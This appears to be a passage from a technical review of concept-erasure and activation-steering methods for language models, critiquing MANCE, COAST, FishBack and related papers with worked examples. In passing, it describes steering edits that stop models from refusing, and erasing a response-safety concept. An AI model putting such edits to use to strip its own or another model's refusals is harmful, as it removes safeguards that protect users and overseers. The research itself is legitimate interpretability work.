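The same mechanism makes it harder to remove a behaviour. If a small edit weakens the behaviour without carrying the activation over a barrier, the next few layers may partly undo it. A probe at the edited layer would miss this, so later layers and the model's output also need testing.

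## Erasing a concept while staying on the manifold

Every point on a concept manifold represents some value of the concept, so no point represents its absence. Moving along the weekday circle can change Tuesday to Friday, but it can't produce an activation with no day. The centre of the circle is equally far from all seven days, but it is off the manifold.

### What removal can mean

One option is to give every activation the same value. If an edit moves every activation to Wednesday, the activations stay on the manifold and no probe can recover the original day from the circle. But the model may then behave as though every day were Wednesday. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term "spoofing" for cases where a replacement value misleads the model as well as withholding information from it. Using the constant that gives the model the lowest loss reduces spoofing but may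 not eliminate it, because every available value may carry some information about the input.

A fixed value makes more sense when the aim is to stop a behaviour. For example, an edit can stop refusals by setting the refusal component to its average value on prompts the model answers.

The other option is to make the classes indistinguishable. If h' is the edited activation, this requires

p(h' | concept present) = p(h' | concept absent)

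No probe of any kind can then do better than guessing, and no activation has to represent "no value". An exact transport map would also meet this condition by moving one group onto the other, but applying it requires the group label of each new activation, and an eraser has to work without that label.

Even when an edit makes the classes indistinguishable, the concept may still be recoverable with other information about the input. Suppose half of all prompts are violent, half are refused, and the two properties are independent. If the edited activation records only whether the two properties match, meaning the prompt has both or neither, it gives no information about refusal on its own. But anyone who also knows whether the prompt is violent can tell whether it is refused. Attention may bring that information to later layers from other tokens.

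He and colleagues give the abstract version of this example. They also extend their result on associated concepts beyond linear probes. Even if an edit erases refusal perfectly, refusal remains partly readable once violence is known, unless the edit destroys all information about violence. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information an edit can keep while erasing a concept perfectly. Its erasure function assumes that only finitely many activations are possible, and their distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

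### Erasers aimed at nonlinear probes

Practical methods try to approximate indistinguishability. Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), from Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extends INLP's repeated projections to nonlinear probes. It trains a small neural network f whose output is positive when the concept seems present and negative when it seems absent, then moves each activation towards the boundary where f is zero:

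h' = h − f(h)∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²

The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the probe's output rises fastest. IGBP then trains a new probe on the edited activations and repeats the edit. With a linear probe, the formula reduces to ordinary projection.

Suppose f(h) = x² − 4, where x is the first entry of the activation, so that values above 2 or below −2 indicate the concept. An activation with x = 3 moves to x = 2.17, and one with x = 1.5 moves to x = 2.08. The two activations started on opposite sides of the boundary and are now close together.

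On word embeddings, a new nonlinear probe of a different type recovered gender with 94.4% accuracy after INLP and 69.9% after IGBP, which is still well above chance. The boundary is also a questionable place to move activations, because if the two classes form separate clusters, a good probe puts its boundary in the gap between them, where ordinary activations are rare.

LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps the edit linear and uses a stricter criterion. It searches for an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two classes:

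MMD² = (average similarity within class A) + (average similarity within class B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The method measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel like the one in Kernelized Activation Steering. With this kernel, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. The method works better after a first pass with LEACE.

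The projection can remove information that is useful for other tasks. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from BERT activations for short biographies, from which a nonlinear probe had predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced the probe's accuracy to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from guessing, but accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. They acknowledge that a linear projection may have to delete a large subspace when the model encodes the concept nonlinearly.

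In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of networks to re-encode the activations. Each network minimises a kernel measure of dependence between its output and the unwanted label. The measure is high when pairs of activations that resemble each other also tend to share a label. The training also preserves the output's dependence on the original activation and, if task labels are available, on a task worth keeping. Between one network and the next, an eigenvalue calculation selects features that help with the task and have no measured dependence on the unwanted label.

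On three datasets with BERT, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes to near chance, while the best earlier method left 8 to 14 points of leakage. Task accuracy fell more when Obliviator had no task labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off between erasure and task accuracy, using an autoencoder that needs no task labels. Its guarantees depend on the whole population of activations meeting certain conditions.

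A practical drawback of using Obliviator for steering is that its output may have a different number of entries from the original activation, in which case the output can't go straight back into the model.

### The Manifold Constraint Hypothesis

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (July 2026) proposed confining erasure to the manifold of ordinary activations. Their Manifold Constraint Hypothesis predicts that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold will preserve other concepts better than unconstrained edits.

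The manifold here is the region that all ordinary activations occupy, not the curve for one concept. A researcher can therefore estimate it from unlabelled text, without ordered values of a concept. Avitan and colleagues estimate that activations for a sycophancy dataset vary in only 34 to 53 independent directions, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The hypothesis is plausible because later layers learned to process ordinary activations. However, staying on the manifold does not necessarily preserve other concepts. If two concepts usually change together in ordinary text, a move along the manifold may change both, just as a traveller on the surface of the globe can change latitude and longitude together.

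### One round of MANCE

MANCE, short for manifold-aware concept erasure, uses the gradient of a nonlinear probe, like IGBP, but removes the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Each round works as follows:

1. Take a nonlinear probe f trained to detect the concept, and scale its gradient at the activation h to length 1. Call the result u.
2. Find the nearest neighbours of h among the original, unedited activations.
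3. Run PCA on these neighbours and keep the leading directions v₁, …, vᵣ. They span the estimated tangent space.
4. Keep only the part of u in that space, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary widely: d = Σ σⱼ(vⱼ·u)vⱼ, where σⱼ measures the variation along vⱼ.
5. Scale d to length 1, which gives the direction e, and move h along it.

The move is

h' = h − λ(h·e)e

and the cap on its size is

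λ = min(64, 0.1·R / |h·e|)

where R is the average distance from h to its neighbours. The activation therefore never moves more than a tenth of the way to its typical neighbour in one round. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new probe after every eight, because removing the most obvious trace of the concept can expose others.

Take an activation h = (3, 4, 7) whose neighbours vary twice as much along the first entry as along the second and not at all along the third. Suppose the scaled gradient is u = (2/7, 3/7, 6/7), which points mostly along the third entry. The tangent space covers only the first two entries, so projecting u onto it leaves (2/7, 3/7, 0). Doubling the first entry gives (4/7, 3/7, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives e = (0.8, 0.6, 0).

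The component of h along e is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. If R is 10, the largest allowed move is 1, so λ = 1/4.8 ≈ 0.21 and the result is (2.2, 3.4, 7). An unconstrained step would have changed the third entry most, even though none of the neighbours differ there.

If λ is 1, the move is an ordinary projection that deletes the activation's component along e. If the component is smaller than the allowed distance, λ is greater than 1 and the move pushes the component past zero. For example, a component of 0.05 with an allowed move of 1 gives λ = 20 and ends at −0.95. Such overshooting must be common, because λ averaged about 29 in the language-model tests.

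Because step 5 scales the direction back to length 1, the edit keeps its full strength even when little of the gradient lies in the tangent space. In the example, the part of u in the tangent space has length 0.52, but the activation still moves a distance of 1. Avitan and colleagues also say that the projection automatically weakens the edit in such cases, but the rescaling undoes that weakening.

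The cap applies to each round separately, so it doesn't limit the total distance. Sixty moves of a tenth of R could add up to six times R. MANCE also recalculates R each time, so an activation that has drifted away from its neighbours may move further in the next round.

### MANCE+ and MANCE++

Two variants of MANCE first remove the simpler traces of a concept. MANCE+ starts with LEACE, which equalises the class means. MANCE++ then adds a step called CovMatch, which finds the two directions along which the classes differ most in variance and projects them out. CovMatch can remove an axis along which the classes have the same mean but different spreads, which LEACE does not remove.

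LEACE and CovMatch both apply one global formula and don't account for the local shape of the manifold. The best-performing versions therefore start with unconstrained edits and follow the hypothesis only in later rounds.

### Leakage within a budget

Avitan and colleagues tested activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each concept to erase came with a control, another concept that the edit should preserve:

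| Concept to erase | Control |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | which answer the text prefers |
| Gender in short biographies | profession |
| Safety of a response | helpfulness |

This gives 39 settings, each with 7,200 examples for fitting the eraser, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. Another 80 tests used images of faces, with activations from the image model CLIP. For each of 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat, the controls were either the five most correlated attributes or the five least correlated.

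Avitan and colleagues compare methods under the same damage budget, the maximum number of percentage points by which accuracy on the control may fall. For each method in each setting, they choose the round within the budget whose leakage is closest to zero. Coverage is the number of settings in which a method has at least one round within the budget. The average leakage excludes the other settings, so a method can look better if it has no round within the budget in the hard ones.

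The table gives average leakage in percentage points, with coverage out of 39 in brackets. AmbCE++ is MANCE++ without the manifold constraint.

| Method | Control may lose 1 point | Control may lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
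| AmbCE++ | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

With a budget of 3 points, MANCE++ leaves almost no measured leakage in the 37 settings it covers. With a budget of 1 point, MANCE+ is better because it has slightly lower leakage and covers five more settings. CovMatch uses some of the budget before the MANCE rounds begin.

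Running MANCE after other erasers also reduced leakage. With a budget of 1 point, it lowered the average size of the leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points when run after INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 when run after IGBP.

The paper's results for Obliviator are inconsistent. One table lists 39 covered settings and 4.3 points of leakage, while another lists only 13 settings and no leakage. The setting-by-setting results fit the first table, with leakage reaching zero in 13 of the 39 settings.

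### Which concepts are hard to erase

The averages hide large differences between concepts. The next table shows the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe, in percent, averaged over the 13 models. The results for MANCE++ use a budget of 5 points.

| Concept | Guessing | LEACE | LEACE and CovMatch | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
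| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

Linear edits are enough to erase sycophancy. LEACE alone left no measured leakage in the three Qwen models but left 37 points in Mistral-7B. CovMatch removed nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for the manifold rounds to remove, so the classes seem to have differed mainly in mean and variance.

Gender is the hardest of the three to erase. With a budget of 1 point, MANCE++ reached chance in only 3 of the 13 models, and it left 21.5 points of leakage in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a budget of 5 points, it reached chance in 12 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

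In the image tests, MANCE++ erased concepts less completely when the controls were closely correlated with them. With a budget of 3 points and the least correlated controls, it covered all 40 attributes, with an average leakage of 0.0 points. With the most correlated controls, it covered 34, and the average leakage was 2.6 points. For the attribute "male", the probe stayed 37.3 points above chance with correlated controls, the same as after LEACE, while leakage was zero with uncorrelated controls.

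No path could fully avoid this conflict. The correlation between "male" and "wearing lipstick" has a magnitude of about 0.8. If each attribute applied to half the images, one would predict the other 90% of the time. If a probe can still detect lipstick accurately, its output can therefore be used to predict sex well, whatever the eraser did to the activations.

### The unconstrained comparison

The evidence for the hypothesis comes mainly from comparing MANCE++ with AmbCE++, which leaves much more leakage but was tested in fewer settings. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference in leakage to the manifold constraint. But AmbCE++ differs from MANCE++ in two ways: it uses the full gradient instead of the tangent part, and it replaces the cap for each activation with a single strength, λ = 29.31. This is the average λ in MANCE++, which they say gives both methods the same effective step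 size.

Edits with the same average λ can move activations by different distances. Suppose two activations have components of 4 and 0.05 along the edit direction, and the cap limits each move to a distance of 1. MANCE++ uses λ = 0.25 for the first and 20 for the second, an average of about 10. If λ is fixed at 10 under the same formula, the first activation moves 40 and the second only 0.5.

The results suggest that AmbCE++ took steps that were too large. LEACE and CovMatch alone stayed within the 1-point budget in 30 settings. AmbCE++ starts with the same two edits but stayed within the budget in only 20, so in at least ten settings even its least harmful round exceeded it. With the least correlated image controls and a 5-point budget, where large steps do less measurable harm, AmbCE++ stayed within the budget for all 40 attributes and left only 0.7 points of leakage.

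A fair test would use the full gradient and keep the cap, so that both methods move each activation equally far. A second control could project the gradient onto a random subspace with as many dimensions as the tangent space. If MANCE++ beat both controls, its advantage would have to come from the direction of the edit. The existing comparison shows that the tangent constraint and the cap work well together, but the cap alone might explain most of the benefit.

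### How reliable the scores at chance are

Avitan and colleagues chose the best round using the same test data they report results on, and used the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes. The random error in a probe's accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 2,400 test examples and about 3 with 300 test images, so picking the best of 60 rounds makes leakage look somewhat lower than it is. LEACE produces only one result, so it doesn't benefit from this selection. IGBP and INLP also had several rounds to choose from and still left far more leakage, so selection alone can't explain the lead of MANCE++.

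The probe is a bigger concern. The one that measures leakage has 128 hidden units and trains for 200 steps, while the one inside MANCE has 512 and trains for 800. The smaller probe missed information in at least one case. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, it scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly what guessing gives, but 60.6% after LEACE and CovMatch. CovMatch only deletes directions from the output of LEACE, so it can't have added information about gender, and that information must already have been there after LEACE.

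If a probe sometimes fails in this way, choosing the best of 60 rounds can select a round in which the probe failed. Akbari and colleagues guard against this by reporting the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes.

The results on gender are also hard to reconcile with the results on profession. If a probe can still recover professions from the edited activations, we can predict gender by choosing the more common one for each profession. This should beat chance when some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, unless the probe's errors happen to cancel the pattern. With a budget of 5 points, MANCE++ loses only 1.4 points on professions on average, so some information about gender probably remains even though the measured leakage is zero.

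Training a separate probe within each profession could check for a different kind of leakage. Pont and Garth do this with one linear probe for each task label, so the probe can't infer the concept from the task label. They also train a nonlinear probe, and they interpret their results as better preservation at equal linear leakage, not as complete removal of the concept.

### From edited activations to generated text

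Avitan and colleagues measured everything with probes. They never put the edited activations back into a model to generate text, so the experiments can't show whether erasing sycophancy makes a model less sycophantic. MANCE, unlike Obliviator, keeps the number of entries in each activation the same, so this test is possible. The test matters because they edited activations halfway through each model, and the remaining layers could rebuild the concept from other tokens or respond badly to the change.

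Each language-model setting also has only one control, and none of the controls cover the model's general abilities, such as fluent writing or arithmetic. An edit could therefore preserve information about professions but damage the model's grammar without the controls showing it.

Running MANCE during generation would also be slow. Fitting and applying it took about eight minutes for one setting on a current high-end GPU, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Once fitted, LEACE applies one affine map to each new activation. MANCE has to keep the original activations in memory, then search them for neighbours and run a new local PCA in each of up to 60 rounds per token.

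## Penalising changes by the damage they do

MANCE protects other concepts by limiting where an edit can move an activation. Another approach is to allow every edit but penalise the changes it makes by how much they damage other concepts. The target usually fixes only one number, such as an activation's cosine with v, and leaves thousands of other dimensions free. Many edits therefore reach the same target, and one can choose the edit that damages other concepts least.

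Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a method called COAST. It scales the activation h to length 1 and finds the new activation x that solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with ‖x‖ = 1 and v·x = γ

Here γ is the chosen cosine with the concept direction v, and the matrix Σ determines how heavily a change in each direction is penalised. If Σ is diagonal, the penalty is a weighted sum of the squared changes to the activation's entries. After changing the activation, COAST restores its original length.

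Suppose v = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target cosine is 0.5, and the weights are 1, 1 and 16.

| Edit | Result | Length | Cost along v | Cost elsewhere | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation towards v | (0.5, 0.52, 0.69) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| COAST | (0.5, 0.39, 0.77) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Addition of 0.58v | (0.58, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

Rotation shrinks the second and third entries in proportion, so the heavily penalised third entry falls from 0.8 to 0.69. COAST keeps that entry at 0.77 and lets the lightly penalised second entry fall further. It moves the activation slightly further than rotation does, by 0.54 instead of 0.52, but incurs a smaller penalty. Addition reaches the same cosine without changing the second or third entry, so by COAST's measure addition does less damage here than plain rotation.

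### The search on the sphere

On a globe with v at the North Pole, this h lies on the equator, and the points with a cosine of 0.5 form the parallel at 30° north. Rotation goes due north to that parallel. COAST then moves about 10° along it to the cheapest point. With 4,096 entries the parallel is itself a high-dimensional sphere, and COAST searches it step by step:

1. Rotate h towards v until the cosine is γ (the Slerp formula gives this point).
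2. Compute the gradient 2Σ(x − h), the direction in which the cost rises fastest.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that would change the length or the cosine.
4. Move a short way in the opposite direction, along a great circle of the smaller sphere, so that both constraints still hold exactly.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that with infinitely small steps the search always reaches the point with the lowest penalty. This is not always true, because Σ can link v to other directions. For example, suppose Σ has weights 1, 1 and 4 and a cross term of −0.5 between the first two entries, and h = (0.995, 0.1, 0) has to move to a cosine of 0.5 with v. The search starts at (0.5, 0.87, 0), where the penalty is 1.21, and stays there, although the penalty at (0.5, −0.87, 0) is only 0.70.

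If the penalty is the same in every direction, the first step already gives the point with the smallest penalty. Rotation also minimises the largest possible change to any single concept perpendicular to v. It is therefore a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the other concepts, and COAST can improve on it only if Σ contains real information about them.

### Activations as a stand-in for unknown concepts

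Ideally, we would compute Σ from a list of every concept worth protecting. If f is the direction of one such concept, an edit changes that concept by f·(x − h). Averaging the squared change over all the concepts gives the penalty above, with Σ equal to the average of ffᵀ.

Nobody has such a list, so Nguyen and colleagues use the second moment of ordinary activations, the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, so

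average of hhᵀ = Σᵢ (average of cᵢ²) fᵢfᵢᵀ + terms for pairs of concepts that occur together

A concept therefore gets more weight if it appears often or strongly. A sparse autoencoder could supply explicit concept directions instead, but it would need training for every model and layer. A simple sum over its features would also leave out the terms for pairs of features.

A direction can have a large second moment without carrying information. The third entry in the example would have a weight of 16 if it varied around zero with a standard deviation of 4. It would have the same weight if it were exactly 4 in every activation, although it would then reveal nothing about the input. Conversely, an important concept that rarely appears gets little weight.

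COAST's penalty is also small for changes in directions where ordinary activations hardly vary, which are the directions that lead off the manifold. MANCE avoids those directions to keep the result realistic, and this can conflict with COAST's aim of limiting how much of an activation's usual content changes.

### How much COAST adds to rotation

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored steering success by whether the models stopped refusing requests, and lost ability by accuracy on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than addition. The comparison with plain rotation, averaged over steering strengths, is much closer:

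| Model | Success, rotation | Success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |

The average accuracy of COAST and rotation differs by at most about 0.3 points, or two questions out of 600. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the only benchmark where COAST beat rotation in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. That may be a real benefit, since these problems require several steps of written reasoning. But if every comparison were a coin toss, COAST would win in all four models on at least one of the six benchmarks about a third of the time.

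Almost all of COAST's advantage over addition therefore comes from what it shares with rotation. Both methods keep the length of each activation fixed. This may matter here because the edits, as in Angular Steering, apply to normalised copies of the activations, so no later normalisation corrects the extra length that addition produces. Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring the length after addition made little difference, but they edited the residual stream instead. Both methods also adjust how far they move each activation, while addition moves them all by the same amount. Running addition at a fixed strength with the length restored would separate these two explanations.

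Nguyen and colleagues applied addition and COAST to the Qwen model at various strengths to support the penalty itself. They report a strong negative correlation between the penalty and accuracy on all six benchmarks (r below −0.9). But stronger edits raise the penalty and lower accuracy whatever weights the penalty uses, so ordinary squared distance might correlate just as well.

COAST is at least cheap to run. It slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with the unsteered model.

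### A cost taken from the model's output

FishBack, by Wang and colleagues, penalises an edit by how much it changes the model's prediction of the next token, instead of deriving the penalty from a sample of activations. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the edit, p, and after it, p′. This is the sum of p·ln(p/p′) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

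At the last layer, raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the score changes matter. For a small edit, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and an edit changes their scores by +0.2 and −0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the divergence is about 0.02. The Fisher information F is the matrix that gives this variance for any small edit to the last layer.

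At an earlier layer, a small edit d changes the final activation by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between. This gives

KL divergence ≈ ½dᵀGd, where G = JᵀFJ

G is a version of the pullback metric from the work on fitted manifolds. Let q be the gradient of the concept's score at the edited layer, so that the edit changes the score by about q·d. The cheapest edit that changes the score by ρ is then

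d = ρ·G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose G has the weights 1 and 16, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. An edit along q is (0.5, 0.5), and its damage is ½(0.25 + 16 × 0.25) = 2.13. The formula gives the edit (0.94, 0.06), which changes the concept's score by the same amount with a damage of 0.47. If q were (1, 0), the two edits would be identical. Correcting the metric therefore helps only if the concept's score depends on directions with different weights.

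The metric is very uneven in real models. In GPT-2 Small, its weight is concentrated in the equivalent of 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, an approximation limited to 50 directions gave the equivalent of only three to six dimensions out of 4,096. A steering vector can therefore be far from the optimal direction and still do little damage, if the difference lies along directions that have little effect on the output.

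### Conditions for the optimum

The formula holds only for small edits. For larger ones, FishBack takes up to 30 steps and updates the metric along the way, although in the two larger models it keeps J fixed to save computation. G is also nearly singular, so Wang and colleagues add a multiple of the identity matrix to it, which slightly changes the solution.

The formula minimises the change in the whole prediction, including the intended change. Wang and colleagues prove that it also minimises the change in unrelated content if the concept is separable. For verb endings, separability means that the odds between the two forms are the same for every verb. If "runs" is three times as likely as "run", then "walks" must be three times as likely as "walk". Real predictions can satisfy this only approximately.

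The experiments also use a different direction from the one in the theorem. To guarantee steady progress, FishBack fixes the cosine between its edit and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and uses the formula only for the part of the edit perpendicular to q. In the larger models, the formula's direction had a median cosine with q of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model and layer. FishBack's edits there are at a wider angle to q than the theoretical optimum, so the results do not directly test the claim of optimality.

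### FishBack's results

The tests changed verbs to the third person ("runs"), the progressive ("running") or the past tense ("ran"), in web text where the next word was very likely to be a verb. Each method had to raise the new form's share of probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each level, Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence among all tokens unrelated to the concept. The table gives the median ratio of each method's divergence to FishBack's, with the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower in brackets. For the two larger models, it covers only the early and middle layers.

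| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The second row is the best evidence that the metric itself helps, because the flat-metric version moves along q and leaves out the sideways correction. The last row is a demanding comparison because it uses the best of the other methods, chosen after the results were known. However, FishBack was worse than a simple difference in means in about three cases out of ten.

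The ratios include only cases where both methods reached the target. In Qwen3-8B, the flat-metric version reached 23% to 36% of targets, depending on the layer, while FishBack reached 68% to 75%. The ratio of 2.45 is therefore based on a minority of cases.

Pulling the metric back through the layers also helps. When Wang and colleagues applied F directly at earlier layers, without J, it did worse than FishBack in both GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. In GPT-2 Small, it also did worse than the flat metric at three of the four layers.

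In the larger models, the advantage over the flat metric disappeared about three quarters of the way through the layers, where G was less uneven. The main spline experiments edited an even later layer, so a corrected metric may have offered little benefit there.

FishBack also requires a lot of computation. In the larger models, one edit takes the equivalent of a few hundred passes through the later layers, and each new token would need a new edit. The tests covered only a single next-token prediction, so they don't measure fluency or reasoning over longer text.

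### Removing the sharp part of a steering vector

A related calculation can improve an existing steering vector without adding computation at run time. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a loss that is low when the steered model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. It measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the vector changes. The sharp directions are those in which the slope changes fastest.

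The Hessian has two parts. The first is FishBack's matrix G averaged over prompts, up to a constant, and the second comes from the curvature of the later layers. Azizi and colleagues expect the first part to dominate. If it does, sharp directions are roughly those that FishBack penalises heavily.

They estimate the 15 sharpest directions e₁, …, e₁₅ from 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. They then delete those directions from the difference in means v:

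v' = v − (e₁·v)e₁ − … − (e₁₅·v)e₁₅

The deleted part typically held 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Even at 5%, the length falls only to √0.95 ≈ 0.975 of its original value.

Azizi and colleagues also report a median fourfold fall in curvature across 36 combinations of model, task and layer. This figure is the ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its sixteenth largest, so it compares upper limits on the vector's curvature before and after the deletion, not measured values. The original vector could reach its limit only if it lay entirely along the sharpest direction. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, for example, and 5% of the vector's squared length is in the sharp directions, its curvature is at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, compared with at most 1 after the deletion. The real reduction could be larger or smaller than the ratio of these limits.

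The results on generated text are more persuasive. In all 25 combinations of model, task and layer, the cleaned vector scored better than the original. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, cleaning the vector raised the score of Mistral-7B steered at layer 13 from 0.67 to 0.97. On sycophancy, the original vectors tended to make the models less honest instead of more, and the cleaned ones did less harm. In a repeat with 200 prompts, they improved the honesty score by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting too many directions can reduce the benefit. On sycophancy in Llama, the improvement was largest with 5 directions and smaller with 25.

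However, each task used only one steering strength. In Llama, at a strength of 3, the original vector changed the next-token probabilities by about 19 nats of KL divergence, and cleaning the vector made this change three to four times smaller. Because 19 nats is enormous, the original strength was probably far too high, and reducing it might have achieved part of the improvement. Comparing the vectors, each at its best strength, would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the sharp directions.

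Azizi and colleagues say that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour, because steering along them failed on 53% to 100% of prompts. They count a failure whenever an opposing word is more likely than the target word, without checking whether it was already more likely before steering. Random directions failed on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions, so the sharp directions were often no worse than random ones.

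### Data or model as the source of the cost

COAST protects directions in which activations are large, and FishBack protects directions to which the output is sensitive. These directions may be quite different. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 directions of highest variance with the 15 to which the output is most sensitive, and found an overlap of 0.077 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Two random sets would overlap about as much. The comparison covered only one concept at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but a similar mismatch elsewhere could explain why COAST barely improved on rotation.

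Using the wrong metric can do more damage than using none. In the FishBack example, the true weights were 1 and 16. If they were estimated as 16 and 1, the edit would be (0.06, 0.94) and the true damage would be 7.09, more than three times the damage from ignoring the metric and moving along q. The harm comes from errors that differ between the directions the concept uses. Wang and colleagues show that a metric that is wrong by the same factor in every direction does no harm.

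The model's sensitivity is also an incomplete measure of damage. FishBack measures only an edit's effect on the next-token prediction, but an activation may also hold information that the model will need several words later. An edit could destroy that information without affecting the next prediction. COAST gives such information some weight if it makes up a large enough part of ordinary activations, whether or not the model ever uses it. A penalty based on predictions over many later tokens would address this gap in FishBack, but would take even more computation.

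Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE, a linear erasure edit, has the lowest average penalty under every fixed penalty matrix of this kind, including Σ. A better matrix therefore can't improve LEACE, although it can improve an edit that moves activations to a chosen value.

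## Testing whether a behaviour has been removed

"The behaviour is gone" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is rarer on the test prompts | Compare its rate with and without the edit | A judge that scores style; text too broken to show any behaviour |
| It is absent on new prompts, phrasings and longer conversations | Repeat the comparison on kinds of prompt that played no part in fitting the edit | Too few prompts; averages that hide reversals |
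| The concept cannot be read from the edited activations | Train new linear and nonlinear probes | An old probe, or one that is too weak |
| Later layers or further training do not restore it | Probe later layers; train the model further and repeat the other tests | Checking one layer only; stopping the training too soon |

The claims are ordered from weakest to strongest, but a method may pass a later test without passing an earlier one. For example, MANCE brought leakage close to zero, but nobody has shown that it changes what a model writes.

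### Telling sycophancy from justified agreement

In sycophancy tests, the user usually asks a question with a known answer and favours a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues state the user's opinion in the question and classify each response as honest, sycophantic or other. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a pushback test from Blank and colleagues (2026). The model answers an MMLU question, then the user calls the answer wrong and asks the model to admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers the model changes.

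Either score can reward stubbornness. If the model's first answer was wrong, changing it may be right, and a model that contradicts everyone never counts as sycophantic. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of over-correction. To detect it, a test also needs users who are right. Suppose two edits produce these rates of agreement:

| | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60% | 95% |
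| Edit A | 10% | 92% |
| Edit B | 10% | 15% |

One edit might remove most of a model's sycophancy, while another makes the model disagree with users even when they are right. A test with only mistaken users would rate the two edits equally, so the test should also include users who are correct. Both groups should word their opinions the same way, so that they differ only in whether the opinions are correct. For mistaken users, it helps to choose questions that the model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion, because a model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably defer to the user. For correct users, questions that the model gets wrong on its own test whether it still accepts correction.

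Agreement is only one form of sycophancy. According to Chen and colleagues, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2026) found that agreement and praise lie along different directions, which researchers can steer separately. An edit could therefore remove the compliments from a model's replies and leave it just as likely to endorse false claims. A language model used to rate the replies could miss this if its ratings depend mainly on tone. Checking the chosen answer against an answer key avoids this problem, and praise can be scored separately.

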